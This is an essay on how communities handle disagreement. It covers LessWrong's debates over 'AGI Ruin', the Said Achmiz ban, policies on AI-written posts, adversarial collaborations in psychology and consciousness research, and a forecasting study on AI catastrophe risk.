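Votes can't help with objections that nobody writes down. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One of its main arguments, which Simon Lermen also made against Garriga-Alonso, is that people won't get a second try if a sufficiently powerful AI goes wrong. Yudkowsky had failed several times to write a well-organised version, and preferred publishing "individual rants" to publishing nothing.

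Paul Christiano answered later that month with a list of his own agreements and disagreements. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment commented that they had privately written a similar list when "AGI Ruin" came out. Both lists included the objection that Yudkowsky played down how much researchers could learn from mistakes that don't kill anyone. The student disagreed with both Christiano and Yudkowsky on one point, arguing that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, since nobody can put an AI in charge of a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. The student thought companies might therefore have to deal with some failures early.

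Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept the list private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Several readers blamed Yudkowsky. One argued that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's efforts are, people stop proposing plans, whatever the author intended. Another had questions and criticisms but would never post them on LessWrong because they expected a condescending reply, if not from Yudkowsky, then from someone who had learned from his example.

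Others were less worried. One reader recommended ignoring status and treating "everyone's ideas are awful" as one more claim to check. Someone replied that most people care about status, so a forum has to plan for that. Another reader trusted Yudkowsky more for being blunt, reasoning that someone trying to impress people wouldn't write like that.

The student then listed their reasons in order of importance. The biggest was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post. The second was the fear that people would see a newcomer's opinions as shallow ramblings, just when the student needed a good reputation. They had also expected somebody better known to write a better rebuttal, and Christiano did. Further down the list, they admitted that "AGI Ruin" had made them angry and they hadn't wanted it to show.

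This is only one person's account, but it fits both sides of the argument. Yudkowsky's forceful post drew disagreement from Christiano, a senior researcher who had little to fear. The student stayed quiet mainly because of the work involved in writing a rebuttal, and partly because of status. Once Christiano had published, the student could add the remaining points in a short comment, which was easier and safer.

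Readers suggested ways to make objecting easier. One wanted a thread for ideas that probably wouldn't work, though another disliked calling anybody's sincere thinking dumb. Someone else cited a book about preventing disasters, which advises leaders to arrange regular conversations where junior people don't have to raise problems unprompted, because leaders who merely invite criticism often don't get it.

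### The ban on a prolific critic

LessWrong's moderators decided that one critic, Said Achmiz, was writing too much. He had commented there since 2010, often asking authors for definitions and examples and telling them when their answers didn't satisfy him. He also helped keep the community's writings online and built GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In 2025 Habryka banned him for three years. Habryka estimated that he had spent about 100 hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

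His argument was largely about effort. He guessed that a good reply to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. (Brandolini's law puts the burden on the critic instead.) At that ratio, ten questions that take six minutes each to write would take an author five hours to answer. That would use up most of the six hours that the author in the earlier calculation saved by showing nobody the draft. A critic can also leave at any point without embarrassment, while readers may assume that an author who stops replying has no answer.

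In Habryka's view, Achmiz made this worse by hiding accusations in innocent-looking questions. If an author responded to the accusation, Achmiz denied having made one, and the author came away feeling that much of LessWrong hated them. Habryka wrote that most of the site rejected any general duty to reply to such questions. But people reading a particular post wouldn't know that, so its author still felt obliged to answer.

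The moderators had tried milder measures first. In 2023 one of them, Raymond Arnold, temporarily banned Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a prominent author who had quarrelled with him, until they agreed to change or accept limits. According to Arnold's *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, both had many good qualities but were among the users people complained about most. The moderators then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. They also encouraged authors to block him from their posts, but he criticised authors who did.

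Sabien was one of Achmiz's fiercest opponents. He had kept one post off LessWrong because of Achmiz, and in another he attacked Achmiz's style of commenting as "the willful destruction of gardens of collaborative inquiry". Achmiz couldn't reply to it because Sabien had blocked him. Arnold thought that authors who propose standards for the whole site should have to let everyone comment. This would make such posts less rewarding to write. But Sabien's own answer to people who say they would stop writing if they had to put in so much effort was roughly that the loss is acceptable, and Arnold applied the same answer here.

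Arnold didn't think authors had to keep answering Achmiz. They could downvote him, say they weren't going to engage, perhaps link to an explanation, and move on. Arnold thought Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and that the trouble came from long exchanges. A permanent limit on comments per post might have kept the useful objections and removed most of the burden on authors, though they would still have felt pressure to answer the first comment.

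### The defence of blunt criticism

Zack Davis, whose posts on filtered evidence and debate were discussed earlier, responded to the ban in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Habryka had reported that people commonly either value LessWrong because it forces them to get their arguments together or find it unrewarding because commenters tear apart details that don't matter. He thought both opinions were right. Davis thinks nobody can have the benefit without the annoyance, because a forum can make people argue well only if commenters point out whatever is wrong. An error that doesn't affect an author's conclusion can still mislead a reader. Davis also notes that the people who complained about the commenters didn't claim the commenters were mistaken.

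Checking an argument is often easier than making one, so Davis sees nothing wrong with critics having the easier job. On this view, a persistent critic is a volunteer who checks the author's work. An author who wants the truth benefits from any question that exposes a flaw, and readers can downvote pointless questions.

That is a good answer for the author, but it leaves out the time everyone else spends. Readers have to read a question before they can judge it, and arguments about whether the questions were reasonable took up far more time than the questions did. Habryka lists four threads about Achmiz's commenting and its moderation that total about 192,000 words, which would take nearly 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Achmiz wrote only some of those words, and the moderators wrote many of the others.

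Davis also checked Habryka's evidence that Achmiz had discouraged authors. Shortly before the ban, Habryka had named five of them, including himself, and mentioned dozens more. One, the blogger Scott Alexander, told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had turned from negative to positive. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with both men years earlier, and maintained that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained. Davis found several authors who disliked the comments, but Sabien was the only one who clearly fit the claim that Achmiz was a top reason for not posting.

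Davis would have left the matter to individual authors. Those with at least 2,000 karma (points earned from other users' votes) could already block someone from commenting on their front-page posts, and eight users had blocked Achmiz. Everyone else could still benefit from his criticism. Davis accepts that authors can use this tool to suppress their critics. An author who publishes a deliberately one-sided post and then blocks the sharpest critic shuts out the disagreement that the post was meant to surface.

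People have made a more general case against discouraging criticism on the EA Forum. If people are deterred more from publishing negative judgements than positive ones, readers get a biased picture even if everyone is honest, as in Davis's imaginary society where people paid for mentioning unwelcome facts. The deterrent might be rules about tone, having to consult the people criticised, or losing friends.

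Habryka shares this fear. He describes professional communities where people protect one another's reputations and nobody dares write anything but vague praise, and he believes Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming one. But he was more afraid that LessWrong would fill up with vague contempt, which drives away people with new ideas and teaches readers nothing.

A commenter on the ban announcement argued that people can be honest and critical without being unpleasant, and that those who think otherwise haven't learned how. The milk experiment described earlier offers some support, because rude corrections reduced belief in a false claim no more than polite ones. But Achmiz wasn't openly rude, and the moderators objected to what his questions implied. Davis doubts that the moderators left critics an acceptable way to express contempt. Habryka had written that LessWrong allowed negative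 judgements and that he was objecting to passive aggression. Yet when Davis openly accused people of "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that writing this elsewhere on the site could lead to a ban.

### What an unanswered question shows

In 2020 Achmiz wrote that authors were always obliged to answer simple requests for a definition or an example, and that readers should interpret an author who didn't as ignorant. Habryka quoted this to show that authors couldn't really ignore him. But as Davis points out, Achmiz explained the same day that authors didn't have to reply themselves, because somebody else could answer or the author could address the question in later work. In 2023 he added that people should feel free to "downvote and ignore" comments they thought unproductive.

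Davis also defends drawing conclusions from silence. Authors who can't answer a question are less likely to reply than authors who can, so silence is some evidence that an author can't answer, and no forum rule can change that.

An author's silence may be very weak evidence that they have no good answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an author has a good answer, and assumes that authors without one never reply. If authors with a good answer reply half the time, silence raises the probability that this author has none to 67%. If the author is popular and has time for only one question in ten, silence raises it to only 53%.

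Authors can protect themselves by announcing how much time they will spend on replies. Habryka announced a limit of ten hours for commenting on the ban. Anyone who writes a deliberately one-sided post should set aside more time than most, because they have asked for objections.

Moderators have limited time too. After the ban, a user published a post asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's public lists and turned it into a comment under his announcement. He expected a series of new posts on the subject to take another 100 hours of his time. Davis replied that the moderators' convenience is no reason to make a question harder to find, and that people could discuss the ban without Habryka. Davis's own critique of about 18,000 words did appear as a post on LessWrong.

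### Posts written by language models

A language model can write a one-sided post on any subject in seconds, which leaves readers to do nearly all the work. In 2025 LessWrong's moderators tried to shift some of that work back to writers. In *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, they asked established users who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to vouch for everything in the post. A note at the top of the policy now bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text.

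The moderators replaced most of this policy in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* tells authors to label text that a model wrote or substantially edited, even if a person edited it afterwards. The text can go in a block labelled with the model's name or in a labelled collapsible section. Authors can still use models for research, code and light editing without a label. Software scores each post for signs of machine writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established users. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who looked through the site's rejected posts was surprised by how many the moderators thought a model had written.

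The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to learn that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident at all. The moderators also warn that models add qualifiers and change words when they edit, often without the author noticing, so an author who has carefully decided how strongly to state a claim could easily publish a different claim.

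Neel Nanda objected that the rule treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and edits the result. He thought he would have to label several popular posts, including the one announcing his team's pragmatic approach to interpretability, and that readers would then skip them. The moderators replied that his posts scored zero on their detector and were fine. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator answered that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true, and even experienced users got it wrong too often.

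The EA Forum had a similar problem when it relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some authors disclosed help they didn't need to mention, while others published low-effort machine-written posts and claimed to have edited them substantially. In July 2026 its moderators announced that they would try labelling posts automatically instead.

### Making authors explain their work

Detection software can at best show who wrote the words, not whether the author understands them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use language models freely but asks them to show that they understand the result. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

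For the 2027 conference, nobody can be an author of more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names, and the organisers post every submission publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts. An earlier STOC call for papers had asked authors to post their own papers.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits. The organisers keep the videos private and treat a paper as withdrawn if its video misses the deadline. The requirement therefore adds work for authors, but for reviewers only if they choose to watch.

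Submissions have risen despite the rules. The two previous conferences received about 800 papers each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new policies. The public STOC list had reached 1,665 before the video deadline in November 2026. Some authors may have dropped out rather than record a talk, and there might have been even more papers without the limit of five.

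A forum could borrow the idea by asking anyone who wants to publish a deliberately one-sided post to first answer the best objection in their own words. Asking as much of the people who reply would be a mistake. The student with the private list of disagreements said they hadn't published it mainly because of the effort of writing a proper post, and a compulsory video would have added to that effort.

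## Adversarial collaboration when an experiment can decide

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree do most of the work before they publish. They agree in advance on a test and on what each result would show. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term, disliked the usual alternative, in which one side publishes a critique and the other a reply. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) quotes his complaint that hardly anyone in these exchanges "ever admits an error or acknowledges learning anything from the other".

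### The steps

After trying the method and running into some mishaps, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, suggested how others should go about it. With the later practice of registering a study's plan publicly, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Find a real conflict. Check that the two sides expect different results from the same experiment and aren't just using a word in two senses.
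2. Choose an opponent who is able to admit a mistake, and an arbiter whom both sides trust to settle arguments.
3. Agree on definitions, materials and measures. If one side doubts the other's unpublished data, include a repeat of that experiment.
4. Write down what each side predicts, which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. The arbiter keeps this record, so that nobody can argue later about who predicted what.
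5. Register the plan and set deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
6. Collect the data and leave them in the arbiter's hands. Expect the first experiment to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
7. Publish together. If the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.

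The people arguing about planted-fault tests could do this. The critic thinks the tools that rank highest on planted faults won't rank highest on accidental ones, and a defender thinks they will. They would first have to agree on which tools to compare, what counts as an accidental fault and what "rank highest" means. Suppose they compare ten tools and look at the top three for each kind of fault. The defender predicts that at least two tools will appear in both top threes, and the critic predicts one or none.

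If scores on planted faults were pure noise, two or more tools would match by luck 18% of the time. The critic might refuse to concede unless all three match, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, and the defender might find that unfairly strict. They need to have this argument before they see any data, while neither knows who will benefit from a strict rule.

### A conflict traced to differences in procedure

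In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results about goals at work. Latham's studies suggested that letting people help set their own goals made little difference to their commitment or performance, while Erez's suggested it mattered. They agreed to find out why, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes what they did.

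Latham and Erez each went through the other's studies, and then the three of them listed differences that might explain the results. Latham thought Erez's tasks had seemed less important to the people doing them. Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's talked to one supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goals before getting new ones, and might have resented the change. Erez worked in Israel, which has a more collectivist culture than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked. Finally, in the instructions, Latham thanked people for taking part and described the goal as "difficult but attainable", while Erez just told them what score to reach and how long they had.

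Latham and Erez designed two experiments each, and research assistants ran them. Latham and Erez eventually agreed that assigned goals work as well as jointly set ones if the experimenter also persuades people to accept them, as Latham's friendlier instructions had tended to do. Most of the other differences had little effect, or affected people's commitment but not their performance. The article also reported mistakes the experimenters had made, and ended with separate comments from all three authors, who still didn't agree on everything.

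Like the members of a hidden-profile group, Latham and Erez each knew things the other needed. A one-sided article by Latham might well have provoked a reply from Erez, but Erez would have had little reason to describe the wording of the instructions, because nobody yet suspected that it mattered. According to SIOP, several possible explanations could have been discovered only through the collaboration.

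In 2001 Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. After Locke told them about the 1988 study, they apologised to its authors in *Erratum* (2001).

### Two sides that still disagreed

The 2001 collaboration was about a famous error in reasoning. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

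The dispute was about a version that asks for numbers, such as how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. One group estimates the number of bank tellers and another the number of feminist bank tellers, so no participant can compare the two. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people still made the error. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused this. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" means everybody who is either, and people might understand "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. In an earlier study in Munich, Hertwig's participants estimated that 132 women in 1,000 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but they put the number of "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" at 125.

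Kahneman thought that "who are" gave people too strong a hint. Hertwig suggested a compromise, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that people wouldn't make the error with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted that they would. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

In the first experiment, people also estimated the number of high school teachers. They made the error with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted. They even made it with "who are", which neither man had expected. Hertwig then proposed leaving out the teachers, and the error with "and are" disappeared. Kahneman proposed adding five other categories and having people rank them all first, and the error came back. These are the average estimates for Linda, out of 100:

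| Category | With one other category | Alone | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Each man's follow-up experiment supported his view, but they interpreted the full set of results differently. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted the idea that "and" caused the error. He called the second result a complete surprise, and guessed that people who see only one category read it more analytically. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" mattered less when there were other categories. But he noticed that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and hardly changed the one for "and are". Experimenters might therefore be able to produce or remove the error by choosing what else to ask about.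 The third experiment also used students from a different university, so that comparison isn't clean.

Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people don't judge by resemblance under all conditions. Mellers and colleagues thought an adversarial collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and testable ideas. They had found that other categories matter in a way none of them had foreseen.

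Outsiders tested the disputed point again in 2021, when Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error with Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications. The database records the outcome as mixed because they didn't find the error with a second character, James.

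A later dispute of Kahneman's was resolved more clearly. In 2010 he reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. The two worked together, with Mellers as referee, and reported in 2023 that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. American Scientist attributes the original conflict to standard assumptions in their data analysis.

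### Testing two theories of consciousness

Larger teams have since tried the method on harder questions. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of how the brain gives rise to experience. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network that matters is probably at the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

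Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* two years before the results. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters.

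The team studied 256 people. It measured brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 of them, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Participants watched for a few particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team used a third of the scanner and magnetic data to refine its analysis and tested the predictions on the rest.

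| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back. The team could read both the kind of image and its orientation there. | In the prefrontal cortex as well. The team could tell faces from objects there, but mostly couldn't tell which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back continues throughout. The team found this for the kind of image but not for its orientation. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. The team found only the first response. |
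| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back stay in step for as long as the experience lasts. The team didn't find this. | Prefrontal and visual areas briefly synchronise. The planned measure didn't show this, but an exploratory one did. |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of synchrony at the back of the brain the biggest problem for integrated information theory. The missing synchrony might be partly due to limited data, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. The biggest problem for workspace theory is the missing second response. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, but many responded when an image appeared, so the equipment was probably sensitive enough.

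The researchers expected both sides to keep disagreeing and planned three separate discussions. The neutral researchers set out the main problems for each theory, then supporters of each interpreted the results themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* also notes that workspace supporters have published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They pointed out that theorists could respond to unfavorable results by changing where in the brain they locate consciousness while keeping the theory's mathematical core. Even so, anyone who defends workspace theory now has to explain why the second response was missing, and can't claim that the theory never predicted one.

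Other researchers question whether the method suits this field. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects take years, cost millions of dollars and test only a few of the more than two dozen theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration, notes that every theory has to predict something about the chosen experiment, so researchers may settle for testing a peripheral claim. It adds that one theory may make a confident prediction while others need extra assumptions to make any, which leaves their supporters with little confidence in those predictions.

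*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a companion study of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The paper's authors include supporters of both theories.

### What former adversaries say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations what they thought of the process. They wrote to 87 researchers from 18 projects, including the 1988 and 2001 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects responded, mostly by questionnaire, and three of them had been arbiters.

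Roughly ten people (34%) reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about seven (24%) reported no change, and about twelve (41%) gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said that the project had shown when each side was right, and one objected that scientists' beliefs were irrelevant to science. Another participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

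No respondent reported that the results favoured their opponent. Respondents often said the results supported their own side more, and five complained their opponent hadn't changed enough. Perhaps researchers whose theories did badly were less likely to answer, or perhaps people judge their own experiments generously even after agreeing to the rules. Some results may also have favoured neither side. One arbiter said both sides had usually been "perhaps exaggerating beforehand".

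Most people found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to agree on methods. But when asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Most thought the result was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. One said the usual sequence of article, comment and reply had been far more confrontational. Several became more sceptical of their own field after seeing how easily researchers can design an experiment to support a particular argument.

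The arbiters may have helped keep the peace. They paused heated meetings, pushed busy people to meet deadlines, and sometimes negotiated with each side in a separate email thread. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.

Of the 29 respondents, 27 would take part in an adversarial collaboration again, 18 of them eagerly and nine only in the right circumstances. One would not, and one had retired. But everybody who answered had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues had found one team that gave up on a joint paper and published separately, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. The survey therefore gives a fair idea of what a completed collaboration is like, but not of how likely a new one is to be completed.

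The researchers also relied on people's memories instead of recording their beliefs before and after. Two of the three, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, run the University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which promotes the method. They were open about the missing failures, which counts in their favour, but someone with less invested in the method should repeat the survey.

### Using language models to set up the test

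Language models might make adversarial collaborations easier to start. In 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported using them in a dispute about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). People tend to overestimate this share, but two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it more when the minority in the pictures is also a minority where they live.

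The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where the camps really disagreed, and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and registered two experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. People did overestimate more when the minority faces matched the minority in their own community. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

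This is a clearer change than most of Isch and colleagues' respondents described. But the team didn't compare the project with an adversarial collaboration that used no AI, so the AI may not have contributed to the change. The models did the kind of work that Latham, Erez and Locke needed a joint session to do, but presumably couldn't have found details that neither side had written down.

### Paying before publication

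A one-sided post leaves readers to do the checking that adversarial collaborators do before publishing. Which approach takes more work overall depends partly on how many people will read the result.

The mistaken post in the earlier example caused a net loss of 47 hours, including 45 lost by its 1,000 readers. Suppose the readers' loss grows in proportion to their number and everything else stays the same. If a small adversarial collaboration on the same question took 150 hours and produced no mistakes, the post would use more time than the collaboration once it had more than about 3,300 readers. A project on the scale of the consciousness study would need vastly more readers to justify itself by the time it saved them. Its justification would have to be what people learned from the experiment.

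Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, discusses the value of an opponent who puts in this kind of work. One of her readers cited the chemist George Olah, who said in his Nobel lecture that a good way to deal with errors is "to have an enemy" willing to spend a vast amount of time looking for them. Few people on a forum have a critic willing to spend that much time on their errors, but an adversarial collaborator has agreed to do so.

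### The case for wider use

In "Teams of Rivals", Stephen Ceci, Cory Clark, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams argue that adversarial collaboration should become much more common. Many social scientists already register their plans and share their data, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient results. But a team of like-minded people can register a test that their theory is almost sure to pass. The four think an opponent on the team would insist on a harder test.

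They call this severe testing, after the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In Mayo's account, data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. In the planted-fault example, suppose the defender ran the comparison on five separate sets of models and reported only the best match. Even if planted faults were uninformative, the chance that at least one set would show two or more matching tools would be 64%, compared with 18% for a single planned comparison. The reported match would look the same in both cases, but it would be much weaker evidence if it was the best of five.

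Mayo agrees with the four and wants to extend the method to arguments about statistics itself, where rival camps mean different things by a "good test". She invited three of her critics to work with her on their disagreements. She expects such projects to show people who rely on research how fragile its conclusions can be, more than to produce agreement. She demands severe tests only when someone really wants to find something out. In a reply to a commenter, she quoted her own view that it is often "entirely proper" to gather information for one side and ignore the rest. By her standard, an author who posts a one-sided argument to learn whether it is true still needs a test that the argument could fail.

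To attract more researchers, the four suggest special funding, dedicated journal sections, and bonuses for people who work with a rival. They also note that anyone who refuses an invitation risks being replaced by someone who will defend their work less keenly. These incentives could weaken the method, though. The people Isch and colleagues surveyed often advised choosing opponents who are curious and humble, and researchers who join for a bonus, or to stop someone else from representing them, may be neither. Researchers who suspect their theory is wrong also have the most reason to stay away, so the method may miss the disputes that an experiment could settle most easily.

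Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) complains that adversarial collaborations remain rare, don't overcome their authors' biases, and tend to end with a call for more research. The blog suggests that AI could help declare winners. That would suit a dispute like the one over planted faults, where the two sides can agree beforehand on how to score the result. It would have been less useful to Hertwig and Kahneman, who agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what caused them.

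The method also needs a question that an experiment can answer within a reasonable time. Someone could compare auditing tools in a few weeks. But Soares didn't expect any clear warning before the sharp left turn, and Christiano couldn't get a version of the argument concrete enough to test. People with disagreements like theirs can still use the early steps, choosing an opponent and writing down what would change their minds. A group of forecasters did this when they disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

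## Structured disagreement when no experiment can decide yet

The forecasters were arguing about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. Nobody can run an experiment to settle the question, so they looked for events in the next few years that ought to change somebody's forecast.

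### Two months of arguing about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results of a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, and 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

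Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes.

The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. The arguments may explain little of even these small changes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

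Misrepresentation doesn't seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones the other side wrote for itself. Both sides listed, for example, the arguments that killing everybody is hard and that the case for danger rests mainly on theory. A few participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. But the two groups could describe each other's views well and ended up more than a hundredfold apart, so an author should be cautious about expecting a disagreement to shrink once people have corrected each other's misunderstandings.

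### What would change people's minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

An alarming event isn't necessarily a crux. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public copy of the project's data, a sceptic under the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the most expensive cyberattacks and that a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would have kept that estimate whether or not this happened.

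A surprising event may not change people's views much. One question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. It would surprise both groups if it happened, but by their own forecasts it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median worried participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't.

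The worried group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. Even so, an author hoping to persuade the other side may need to find a critic whom that side already trusts.

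The question whose answer was most likely to bring the groups closer to agreement was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic put it at 1% and the median worried participant at 25%.

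### One crux in numbers

Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues worked through a typical one, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance of a yes on the METR question, and would then go up to 30.5%. That fixes Yael's forecast after a no, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

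(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4%

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates of a yes into one of 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is then

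0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

So the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. The reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points, on the report's own measure, which uses logarithms.

Even that one point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a yes is. Using Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because it would be inconsistent for Yael to expect to become less worried on average, and Yael doesn't expect Blake to move much. Using Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the answer will probably be no and Yael will become less worried.

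Answering the same question should narrow the disagreement more for another pair, Flint and Riley, who put the chance of a yes at 1% and 55%. By the same arithmetic, it should close about 5 of the 28.9 points between them. A good crux is therefore one that both sides care about and predict differently. The claim about planted faults would be a poor crux if the tests' defenders also thought it 70% likely.

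The best question closed so little of the gap for several reasons. Events before 2030 may not reveal much about 2100. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to move much, since even a 10% chance of rising to 1% would account for the whole 0.1%. Nobody forecast what they would think if several of the events happened together, which might matter far more than any one of them.

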